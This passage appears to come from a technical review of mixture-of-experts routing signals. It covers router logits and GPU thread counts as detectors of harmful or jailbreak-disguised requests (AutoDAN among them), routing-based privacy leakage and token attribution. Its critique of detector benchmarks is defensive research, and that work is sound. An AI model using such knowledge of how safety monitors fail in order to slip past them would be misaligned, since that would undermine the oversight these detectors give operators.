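Combining router logits from several layers may recover information that a single router loses. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) predicted the type of reasoning a model was using from its internal state at a single token. Router logits from one layer scored about five points below the best residual-stream layer. Combining the logits from nine layers raised the score to 0.659, level with the residual stream's 0.658, using about half as many numbers. InnerExpert also combines layers, but *Routes of Reasoning* tested whether they could identify types of reasoning rather than errors.

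Router entropy gives weaker results in tests of whether it can identify unfamiliar input. *Variational Routing* (2026) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Granite-MoE on elementary science questions, then tried to detect questions from other datasets. Ordinary router entropy had an average AUROC of 0.652. A modified router that learns a range of plausible scores for each expert, instead of a single score, reached 0.749 when the size of that range was the signal. Standard routers may therefore lack a good measure of their own uncertainty, though training can add one. These tests also measured detection of unfamiliar questions, not wrong answers.

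A signal that predicts errors may still add nothing to what the output's confidence already shows. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, using image classifiers that route information between layers instead of between experts. Across 24 trained models, a predictor that used both confidence and routing entropy did better than the same predictor with the routing values shuffled between images, but worse than a predictor that used confidence alone. With only the shuffled comparison, the researchers would have concluded that routing entropy helped.

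Liang and colleagues also tested their method by adding artificial routing effects of known size. The method recovered only 24% to 59% of the largest effect, so it could have missed a small real benefit. InnerExpert's current inputs don't include output probabilities, so the equivalent test would be to train one classifier on output probabilities alone and another on output probabilities and the routing signals.

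## Router logits and GPU records as detectors of harmful requests

A classifier can use routing signals to look for harmful requests, much as InnerExpert uses them to look for hallucinated words. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. During this stage, called prefill, its routers select experts for every prompt token, so a detector based on these selections can raise an alarm before the model answers. However, the detector classifies the request rather than the output, so a harmful request counts as a positive case even if the model would have refused it.

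### Router logits at the last prompt token

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built such a detector for mixture-of-experts models that accept both images and text. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the image and text as usual.
2. Collect the router logits of every layer at the last prompt token, and join them into one list.
3. Rescale each number using its average and spread in the training data, then pass the list to a logistic regression, which returns the probability that the request is unsafe.
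4. If the probability is 0.4 or higher, replace the answer with a fixed refusal. Otherwise, let the model answer normally.

The last token is a natural choice because only that position can attend to the whole prompt. Qwen3-VL-30B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so the classifier takes 6,144 router logits as inputs and has 6,145 parameters, including its constant. For Kimi-VL, the classifier has 1,729 parameters. The model computes the router logits anyway, so the detector needs no additional run.

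The training and test requests come mainly from *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes harmful requests that combine a harmless image with a harmless question. The table shows error rates in percent. An error is a refusal for harmless requests and an answer without a refusal for the other four categories.

| Request | Qwen3-VL, no detector | Qwen3-VL, detector | Kimi-VL, no detector | Kimi-VL, detector |
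|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Harmful only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless text, harmful image | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |
| Harmful text and image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 33.6 | 4.4 | 67.8 | 5.4 |

The average gives false refusals little weight, because only one of the five categories is harmless. A system that refused everything would have an average error of 20%, which is lower than the best results from the other methods Yang and colleagues tried (23.1% on Qwen3-VL with a safety instruction and 25.0% on Kimi-VL with fine-tuning). The detector is clearly better than refusing everything, but its false refusals would matter more in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, divided evenly among the four harmful categories, only 15% of the requests flagged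 on Qwen3-VL would be harmful, and only 7% or 8% of those flagged on Kimi-VL.

### Shortcuts and missing harmless requests

Some of the errors counted when the model ran without the detector were harmless answers. Yang and colleagues identified refusals mainly by matching phrases, so any other answer to a request labelled unsafe counted as a successful attack. For example, one request in the harmful-image category paired an internet meme with a question about common features of modern kitchens, and the model's description of kitchens counted as a failure. The detector also refused a harmless question about what type of house a photograph showed.

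The text of a HoliSafe request can also reveal its label. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested 14 small models on pairs of safe and unsafe requests that shared the same image. The best AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of request was 0.914 without the image and 0.890 with it. The text alone might therefore explain much of the router detector's success, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the detector with a classifier trained only on the text.

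Another of their experiments also suggests that the detector relies on the text. They left one harmful category out of training and then tested the detector on it. For harmful images with harmless text, the error rate on Qwen3-VL rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, almost the same as without a detector. The training data still contained harmful images, but always with harmful text, so the classifier could learn to rely on the text. For requests that are harmful only when the image and text are combined, the error rate rose from 2% to 32%.

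These failures contrast with the detector's perfect results on two outside test sets, where it flagged every request for both models without retraining. But neither set contains harmless requests:

- MIS-hard has 510 examples, each pairing a neutral question with two images that together imply a harmful purpose, according to Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*.
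- *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) builds its 5,040 examples from unsafe key phrases, and *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) describes all of them as having malicious intent. Yang and colleagues used the examples with images from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

A detector that refused everything would also score perfectly on both sets, so the results provide no evidence about false refusals. The images in MIS-hard are also computer-generated, so a detector that had learned to flag unfamiliar or artificial images would do equally well. Harmless questions about the same kinds of images would test for this.

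MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, indirectly measures false refusals on unfamiliar material. The detector lowered accuracy from 43% to 41.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 43% to 37% on Kimi-VL. If the detector was equally likely to refuse questions the model would have answered correctly and incorrectly, the drop on Kimi-VL would mean that it refused about 14% of the questions (6 divided by 0.43). This is close to the 12% false-refusal rate on HoliSafe. Random sampling of the models' answers could also account for some of the drops in accuracy.

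### Router logits compared with hidden states

A router multiplies the layer's normalised hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, so its logits are $r = Wh$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then computes

$$w^{\top} r + b = w^{\top} W h + b = (W^{\top} w)^{\top} h + b$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on $h$ with weights $W^{\top}w$. Every linear classifier on the logits therefore has an exact equivalent on the hidden state. For example, suppose $h$ has three numbers and two experts have scores $r_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $r_2 = h_1 - h_2$. A detector that computes $2r_1 - r_2$ gives the same result as one that computes $h_1 + 3h_2$. The reverse is not true, because no combination of the two scores recovers $h_3$. The logits would be useless if only $h_3$ indicated harm.

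The same argument applies to logits joined across layers, provided the other classifier receives the hidden states of all those layers. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this, because rescaling is also linear. The equivalence holds for the normalised state but not exactly for the raw residual stream, because normalisation is not linear.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits the hidden state into a part that affects the router and a part that cannot. In Qwen3-30B, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and each layer has 128 experts, so the router can respond to at most 128 independent directions. Across six models, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the part that cannot affect the router, especially in the middle layers.

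Information that one layer's router cannot access may still affect the next layer's router. Ye and colleagues found that this invisible part predicted the next layer's top expert with about 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the visible part. This may explain why combining logits from several layers works better than using logits from only one.

Yang and colleagues directly compared their detector with a linear classifier on Qwen3-VL's final hidden state. The table gives error rates in percent.

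| Input to the classifier | Harmless | Harmful only in combination | Harmful image | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, all layers | 5.5 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Hidden state, final layer | 9.5 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 5.3 |

Neither detector made errors in the other two categories. This result does not contradict the algebra, because the first classifier used 48 layers and the second used one. The difference comes mostly from false refusals, which another threshold might change. Every rate in the per-category table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test requests per category rather than the 1,000 the paper reports. If so, the gap in false refusals is between 11 and 19 requests. The hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.989, but the paper gives no AUROC for router logits.

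Router logits could still be the better input in practice. Joining the hidden states of all 48 layers would give the classifier 98,304 inputs but only about 5,200 training examples, so it could easily learn accidental patterns. The logits reduce this to 6,144 inputs. Using 64 randomly chosen experts in each layer gave almost the same error rates as using the 64 with the largest weights, so the detector did not depend on a few special experts.

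A fairer comparison would give both classifiers the same layers and the same number of inputs. *Routes of Reasoning* did this for types of reasoning, and its nine-layer router classifier did about as well as one that used residual-stream vectors from the same layers, compressed to the same size. In a separate test on longer passages, routing scored 0.709, while a text classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.566. Yang and colleagues made neither comparison in their study of harmful requests.

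### RouteScan: expert workloads from GPU records

Reading router logits requires access to the running model, and a cloud provider may not want to give an outside auditor that access or its users' prompts. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a detector that uses only records from the graphics processor (GPU).

A GPU divides each calculation among many small units of work called threads. When more tokens go to an expert, the GPU launches more threads for it. Lv and colleagues checked this relation on OLMoE by recording both quantities for 4,923 expert calculations, and all the points lay along a straight line. The auditor can therefore estimate each expert's workload without seeing the router's output:

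$$n_{\ell,e} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[e \in S_{\ell,t}]$$

Here $S_{\ell,t}$ is the set of experts selected in layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $T$ is the number of prompt tokens. RouteScan divides each workload by the layer's total to make long and short prompts comparable. It then appends four summary statistics for each layer.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, and four of them have workload shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The coverage is 4/8 = 0.5. The effective number of experts, $e$ raised to the entropy of the shares, is 3.3, or 0.41 of the eight. The other two numbers are the gap between these fractions (0.09) and that gap divided by the coverage (0.18). All four come from the workload shares, so they add no information, but they let a linear classifier use some patterns that it couldn't get from the shares alone.

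RouteScan gives more weight to features that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts consistently across datasets, then trains a logistic regression on them. Lv and colleagues tested it on four models and two types of GPU. Each time, they left one benchmark of harmful prompts out of training and tested on it. The ranges below cover the eight combinations of model and GPU.

| Benchmark left out | AUROC | Accuracy |
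|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96–1.00 | 92.5–98.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.97–0.99 | 89.8–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.92–0.98 | 84.6–92.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.98–0.99 | 88.8–94.5% |

The benchmarks that the paper calls "unseen harmful domains" may not cover new categories of harm, since two benchmarks can both contain requests about weapons or hacking. Holding out every request about one kind of harm would be a harder test.

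The harmless prompts also limit what the results show. Lv and colleagues made them by replacing the harmful words in each harmful prompt and keeping the rest. This prevents the classifier from relying on sentence structure, but it makes vocabulary the main difference between the groups. RouteScan may therefore detect dangerous words rather than dangerous intentions. A harder test would include harmless prompts that contain dangerous words, such as a nursing student's question about how a poison harms the body.

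In a second test, the detector was trained on plain harmful requests and on requests disguised by AutoDAN, a method for getting around a model's safety training. It then detected harmful requests disguised in two other ways with AUROCs of at least 0.95. However, the harmless prompts had no disguise, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising the unusual format. The fixed alarm threshold also transferred less well than the ranking. In the worst case, the AUROC was 0.954 but accuracy was only 84.7%.

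An audit would also be difficult in practice because servers commonly process several users' requests together. An expert's thread count would then combine tokens from those requests unless the provider recorded each request separately.

### Privacy and the loss of token order

Workload totals reveal much less of a request's text than individual expert selections do. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* trained a network to reconstruct text from the experts selected at each token. The network recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. An auditor with a complete routing record could therefore read much of what users write. RouteScan's records contain only the totals for each request, which don't preserve the order of the tokens.

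Lv and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from these totals, using medical prompts based on synthetic patient notes. A model trained to reconstruct the prompts achieved a word-overlap score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and recovered no exact names, dates or clinical values. A language model checked 54 of the reconstructions for paraphrased details and found none.

Less specific information did leak. A classifier could distinguish cancer-related prompts from others with an AUROC of 0.746, even in types of scenario it had not been trained on. For severe illness, the AUROC was 0.448, no better than guessing. These tests cover only particular attacks, and a stronger one might recover more. Short prompts are probably at greater risk, because the total for a one-token prompt is the same as that token's individual selections.

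Without the token order, it is also impossible to find the responsible words. Suppose a layer selects one expert per token, and a prompt has three tokens. If the first and third tokens go to expert 1 and the second goes to expert 2, the totals are 2 and 1. The totals are the same if the first and second tokens go to expert 1 and the third goes to expert 2, so nobody can work out from them which token used expert 2.

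With the individual selections, an investigator could divide part of RouteScan's score among the tokens. If the classifier gives expert $e$ in one layer a weight of $\theta_e$, and each token selects $K$ experts, the workload shares $p_e$ contribute

$$\sum_e \theta_e \, p_e = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{e \in S_t} \theta_e$$

The inner sum is the contribution of token $t$ to the detector's score. It would not explain the model's output. A token's contribution might also be high because attention brought in information from an earlier word. Finding the passage that led to an unsafe answer would still require a method such as TracLLM.

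### Small average differences in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found only small differences in routing between harmful and harmless prompts. The study used ten prompts of each kind and recorded how often Mixtral 8x7B selected each of its 256 experts (eight in each of 32 layers).

| Measure | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
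| Experts needed to cover 80% of selections | 176 | 174 |
| Experts needed to cover 90% of selections | 209 | 208 |
| Average share of the most-used expert in a layer | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| Average effective number of experts in a layer | 6.74 | 6.87 |

These measures show how concentrated the routing is, but not which experts the model used, so two groups of prompts could have identical values while using entirely different experts. Siddiky therefore compared the experts one by one. For 216 of the 256, the average share of a layer's selections differed by less than 0.05 between harmless and harmful prompts. Of the other 40, 22 were used more for harmless prompts and 18 more for harmful ones.

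A difference of just under 0.05 is not negligible, since the average share is 0.125. Averaging over a prompt can also hide large changes at a few tokens. Mixtral selects two different experts per token, so an expert can receive at most half of the selections. If 10% of a prompt's tokens are routed differently, an expert's share can therefore change by at most 0.05.

A classifier can also combine many weak differences. Suppose that $n$ routing features are independent and normally distributed, and that each differs between the groups by $\delta$ standard deviations. The best linear classifier then has an AUROC of

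$$\Phi\left(\delta \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta$ is 0.2, one feature gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, but 100 features give 0.92. Real routing features are correlated, so the gain may be smaller, but the principle is the same.

Lv and colleagues saw a similar pattern in RouteScan's data. When they arranged the prompts by overall similarity, without using the labels, the harmful and harmless ones overlapped substantially. A linear method that used the labels found a direction that separated them with an F1 score of 0.892. Because the labels determined that direction, the tests on benchmarks left out of training are stronger evidence of a real difference than this score is.

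Siddiky's data cannot show whether a detector based on Mixtral's routing would work well. There are only 20 prompts, with 256 shares for each, so a linear classifier could almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were random. With so few prompts, it is also uncertain whether the 40 experts with larger differences would show them again on new prompts.

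## Expert switching: whether routing signals explain an output

A detector based on routing can work well even if routing plays no part in producing the outputs it flags. But a routing signal explains an output only if it shows how expert selection changed the output or which input tokens the output depended on. Expert selection also makes other explanations less accurate, because a small change in the input can change which experts run.

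### Jumps that gradients miss

Suppose $f(x) = x$ below 0.5 and $f(x) = x + 2$ from 0.5 up, as might happen when the model switches experts at 0.5. The function rises by 3 between 0 and 1. Its gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 and misses the other 2. Adding points to the path doesn't help, because the gradient at every new point is also 1.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* states the general rule that the total change in the output is the integral of the gradient along the path plus the sum of the jumps, with downward jumps counted as negative. Integrated Gradients computes only the integral.

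The jumps occur even though router scores change smoothly. Suppose a layer keeps its top two experts, and the scores of the second and third experts cross at a point where each would have a weight of 0.2. At the crossing, the layer replaces the second expert's contribution, $0.2E_2$, with the third's, $0.2E_3$, so its output jumps by $0.2(E_3 - E_2)$. This may not affect the final answer, because the two experts may give similar outputs or later layers may cancel the difference.

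### Completeness with free and frozen routing

Nguyen measured the resulting error in Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, using 60 questions. The measure was the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a share of that change. It can exceed 100%. In one condition, the routers selected experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, they reused the experts selected for the real prompt, although the weights of those experts could still change. The table gives the median gap.

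| Points on the path | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the gap was large and did not shrink steadily as points were added. Freezing the selection reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200 points. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x7B also gave large, erratic gaps with recomputed routing. Freezing changed these gaps substantially but did not bring them close to zero. The same code gave almost exact results on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

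Some of the remaining 17% may be ordinary numerical error. On the base version of Steerling-8B, where no expert selection changes along the path, the gap was still 18% at 256 points.

Freezing the expert selection also changes what the scores measure, because the model then runs the experts chosen for the real prompt even when its input is all zeros. If "France" matters mainly because it causes a particular expert to be selected, the scores miss that effect.

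Nguyen's scores usually beat random rankings in deletion and insertion tests, so a ranking of tokens can be useful despite a large gap. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so completeness is a poor guide to which rankings to trust on this model.

### Predicting what happens when an expert is replaced

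*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* compares predictions with actual changes to two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. At the last position of a multiple-choice question, the researchers replaced one active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers. They measured how this changed the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

Their predictor adds an estimate of expert switching to an ordinary prediction from derivatives:

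$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{derivatives}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Both $S$ terms come from a simplified model of how the network responds, built from the original run's router scores, expert outputs and derivatives. Later layers can select different experts in $S_{\text{free}}$ but keep the original ones in $S_{\text{fixed}}$. For example, if the derivatives predict a change of 0.10 and the simplified model gives 0.25 with free selection and 0.12 with fixed selection, the prediction is 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.23.

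The baseline in the table uses first and second derivatives at five points along the path from the old expert's output to the new expert's. The numbers are average errors in logits.

| Questions | Qwen3.6, baseline | Qwen3.6, new predictor | Gemma 4, baseline | Gemma 4, new predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.114 | 0.060 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
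| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.051 |

The predictor reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and by 22–47% on Gemma. A separate test on 24 questions gives better evidence about the cause of the error. When the researchers replaced two or three experts in the real models and forced later layers to keep their original experts, the baseline's error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. The replacements still had more than 90% of their usual average effect, so the error did not fall merely because there was little left to predict. When later layers could select experts freely, using 20 points instead of five hardly changed the error.

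Expert switching therefore explains most of what the derivatives missed in these tests. It was also common with free selection, where replacing two or three experts changed the selection in at least one later layer in 92% of cases on Qwen and 84% on Gemma.

The predictor is not yet practical. On Qwen, it took about 112 seconds to predict the effects of 32 replacements, while making the replacements and running the model took 2.3 seconds. The main results used 32-bit numbers, and in earlier tests with the 16-bit numbers that language models commonly use, the predictor reduced the error by only 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma.

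Expert switching can estimate how replacing an expert would change the answer, but it can't identify which token in the question led the router to select that expert.

### What a router score measures

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* provides evidence that router scores do not measure how much each expert helps with a prediction. If they did, they would be a good starting point for an explanation. The table compares the router's selection with the 32 alternatives in the last layer of Qwen3-30B. It groups tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the word that came next.

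| Average probability from the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's selection was best | Probability, router's selection | Probability, best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For nearly four in five tokens, the choice of experts in this layer made almost no difference, so an expert running on one of these tokens is weak evidence that the model needed that expert.

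The result for difficult tokens makes the router look worse than it is. The best of the 32 alternatives was picked with knowledge of the correct next word, and with that many alternatives, one will often do well by luck. The router's selection ranked in the top ten of the 33 for 36.7% of these tokens, compared with 30% for a random pick, so it was slightly better than a typical alternative, though rarely the best. Retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters, changed how often two models solved competition problems, and this is stronger evidence of poor routing.

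Averages over many tokens also fail to show which experts matter. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to remove from a model, including how often an expert runs and its average routing weight. None reliably predicted how switching off an expert would affect individual tokens. The routing weight at each token did better, but its only significant effect was in a late layer of OLMoE.

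Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) argue in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that a high router score means roughly that a token resembles those the expert processed during training. The score for expert $i$ is $r_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the vector entering the layer and $r_i$ is a vector that the router has learned for that expert. When a token goes to expert $i$, training adjusts both $r_i$ and the expert's input weights along the direction of $x$, so over time both come to reflect the tokens that the expert has processed.

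Higher scores were associated with stronger activity inside the selected experts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues also removed the part of each expert's input along $r_i$, while keeping the selected experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did.

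The experts therefore use the information that the router reads. The score still doesn't measure importance, because strong activity inside an expert may have little effect on the logit under study. The scores also depend on how developers balance the work between experts. In two otherwise identical models, the router vectors of different experts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the usual balancing penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. When the vectors are similar, a token gets similar scores for many experts, and the differences between those scores carry less information.

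The identity of the selected expert is also hard to interpret. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into many features that people can often label. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An average expert's features fell into about 11 of roughly 50 groups, compared with one group for a single specialism and about 17 for random assignment. For example, one expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

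Lasy and colleagues then had a language model describe when each expert runs. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether an expert ran in new passages. The F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of the tokens each expert processed most often. Answering "yes" every time would give 0.26. Routing can therefore be partly explained, but knowing that expert 12 ran is far from knowing why the model wrote a word.

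### Can routing provide cheap token attribution?

Ordinary routing signals are poorly suited to token attribution because a router compares experts for a given token, not tokens with each other. In OLMoE, for example, "The" and "France" each use eight experts per layer, and each token's router probabilities add up to 1. One could compare tokens by how evenly these probabilities are spread, but an even spread doesn't mean that a token influenced the answer.

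The other reason is that, in a model that processes text from left to right, a token's routing cannot depend on anything that comes after it. Suppose a prompt contains a document about a museum, followed by a question. The token "1931" in the document is routed the same way whether the question asks when the museum opened or who designed it. A score based only on that routing would be the same in both cases, although the token should matter much more to the first answer. To be useful, the score would have to combine the document's routing with information from the answer.

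Engineers use routing to decide which image tokens a model can drop to save computation. *FastMMoE* (2025) looks for neighbouring image tokens with similar router probabilities, which suggest that some are redundant, but it judges the tokens' importance from the last text token's attention weights. *MoEMB* (2026) ranks image tokens with a score that needs no attention weights, then drops the lowest-ranked ones from the remaining layers. If a model stays accurate after tokens are dropped, that shows it can do without them on average, but not that the scores correctly rank tokens by their effect on a particular output.

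### Mixture-of-Depths: routers that compare tokens

Some models have routers that do compare tokens. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let each routed layer process only a fixed number of tokens, while the rest skip it. The router gives token $i$ a single score, $r_i = w^{\top} x_i$, and the layer computes

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } C \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

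where $f$ is the layer's attention and feed-forward computation, $\tilde{X}$ the set of selected tokens and $C$ their number. If the five words of "The capital of France is" had scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, a layer with $C = 2$ would process only "capital" and "France". The scores look like attribution, and the model produces them during its ordinary run.

Routing scores carry useful information about where to use computation. The best models processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens in every second layer, and selecting the tokens at random made performance much worse. However, a token may need processing because the word that follows it is hard to predict. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that the tokens processed most often tended to come before uncertain predictions. Later tokens also can't attend to a token in a layer it skips, so its score has to reflect its value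 to them too. Each token therefore gets one score per layer for all later outputs, whereas attribution needs a separate score for each chosen output.

Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, compared routing scores with ablation in image classifiers. They removed one image token at a time from an ordinary model and measured the change in its prediction error. Scores from standard routers correlated only weakly with these changes. In some layers the correlation was negative, so the router tended to give higher scores to less important tokens. Scores based on the average attention each token received in the previous layer had a consistently high correlation with the changes.

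This is the most direct evidence available, and it is unfavourable to learned routers. But the ablations used the original model rather than the retrained one that contained the router. That may favour the attention scores, which come from layers that were already trained in the original model. Image classification also has only one output per image, so the test doesn't show how the scores would work for individual words in a generated answer.

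*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) tested whether masking the selected tokens in routed text changes a prediction more than masking other tokens. The models were about the size of BERT and included a Mixture-of-Depths version. Each condition had 200 examples, and the paper reports many significance tests without correcting for their number. Comparing a fixed score for each word with a score that depends on context gave different results on different underlying models. Its claims do not extend to models with billions of parameters.

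No published study appears to have used ablation to check token scores from the routers of a generative mixture-of-experts language model, so there is no direct evidence that these scores measure a token's influence on an answer.

### Tracing a routing decision back to the prompt

Another approach is to treat the routing decision as the target and attribute it to the input tokens. Lasy and colleagues define an expert's routing margin as

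$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

where $h_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the score it must beat to be selected. If a layer keeps the top two of four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the second expert has a margin of 1 and the third has a margin of −1. The margin changes smoothly while the set of selected experts stays the same, so it has a usable gradient even though the selection itself does not.

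Lasy and colleagues use this gradient to find the internal features that favour an expert. One could carry it back to the prompt and give token $s$, with embedding $x_s$, the score

$$x_s \cdot \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_s}$$

This is input times gradient with a routing margin as the target. It would show which words favoured the selection of an expert, but there are three problems with using this to explain the output.

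Which experts the router selects may not matter, since different sets of experts gave almost the same probability on most tokens in the Qwen3 test. Each margin score would therefore need an accompanying measurement of how much the output changes when another expert replaces the selected one.

A token's effect on expert selection also has a threshold. Suppose the second expert's margin of 1 includes 0.7 from "France" and 0.6 from "capital". If the contributions simply add up, removing either word leaves the expert selected, but removing both causes another expert to replace it. Separate scores for the two words cannot represent this joint effect, and the same problem arises when two passages state the same fact.

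Finally, the number of decisions is large. OLMoE makes 128 expert selections per token, so a 50-token answer involves 6,400 selections. A single backward pass could cover many margins by using their weighted sum, but choosing the weights requires an estimate of how much each selection affects the answer. In later layers, the margins also jump when earlier layers switch experts.

### An experiment that would settle the question

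AT2's calibration against ablation offers a way to test routing scores directly. The experiment could use OLMoE, with questions that follow about 20 retrieved passages, and take four steps:

1. For each prompt, make 32 random ablations of the passages as AT2 does, and record the log-odds of the original answer each time.
2. On the test prompts, repeat the ablations while forcing every remaining token to use its original experts. The difference between the two results shows how much of the passages' influence depends on expert switching.
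3. On 2,000 other prompts, train separate predictors of the ablation effects from attention weights, from routing signals, from both together, and from words and positions alone. The routing signals should include how similar the experts selected for a passage are to those selected for the answer, because the routing of the passage alone cannot reflect the question.
4. Compare the predictors on 400 new prompts, including some from a different task.

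Training would take 64,000 forward passes, the same number as for AT2. Testing each new prompt with free and frozen routing would take another 25,600.

The comparison with words and positions is necessary because a router's selection depends partly on the word. A predictor could use routing to identify names and numbers, which often matter to answers, without measuring how much a particular answer depended on them. If routing signals performed better than words and positions and nearly as well as attention weights, they could provide token attribution with little computation. If they improved on attention weights only when combined with them, they would be useful as a supplement but could not replace them.

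The frozen runs would separately measure how much of a passage's influence depends on expert switching. That share could be large even if the routing signals fail to predict which passages matter. Routing would then be part of the cause of the answer, but investigators would still need ablation or another attribution method to find the text responsible.
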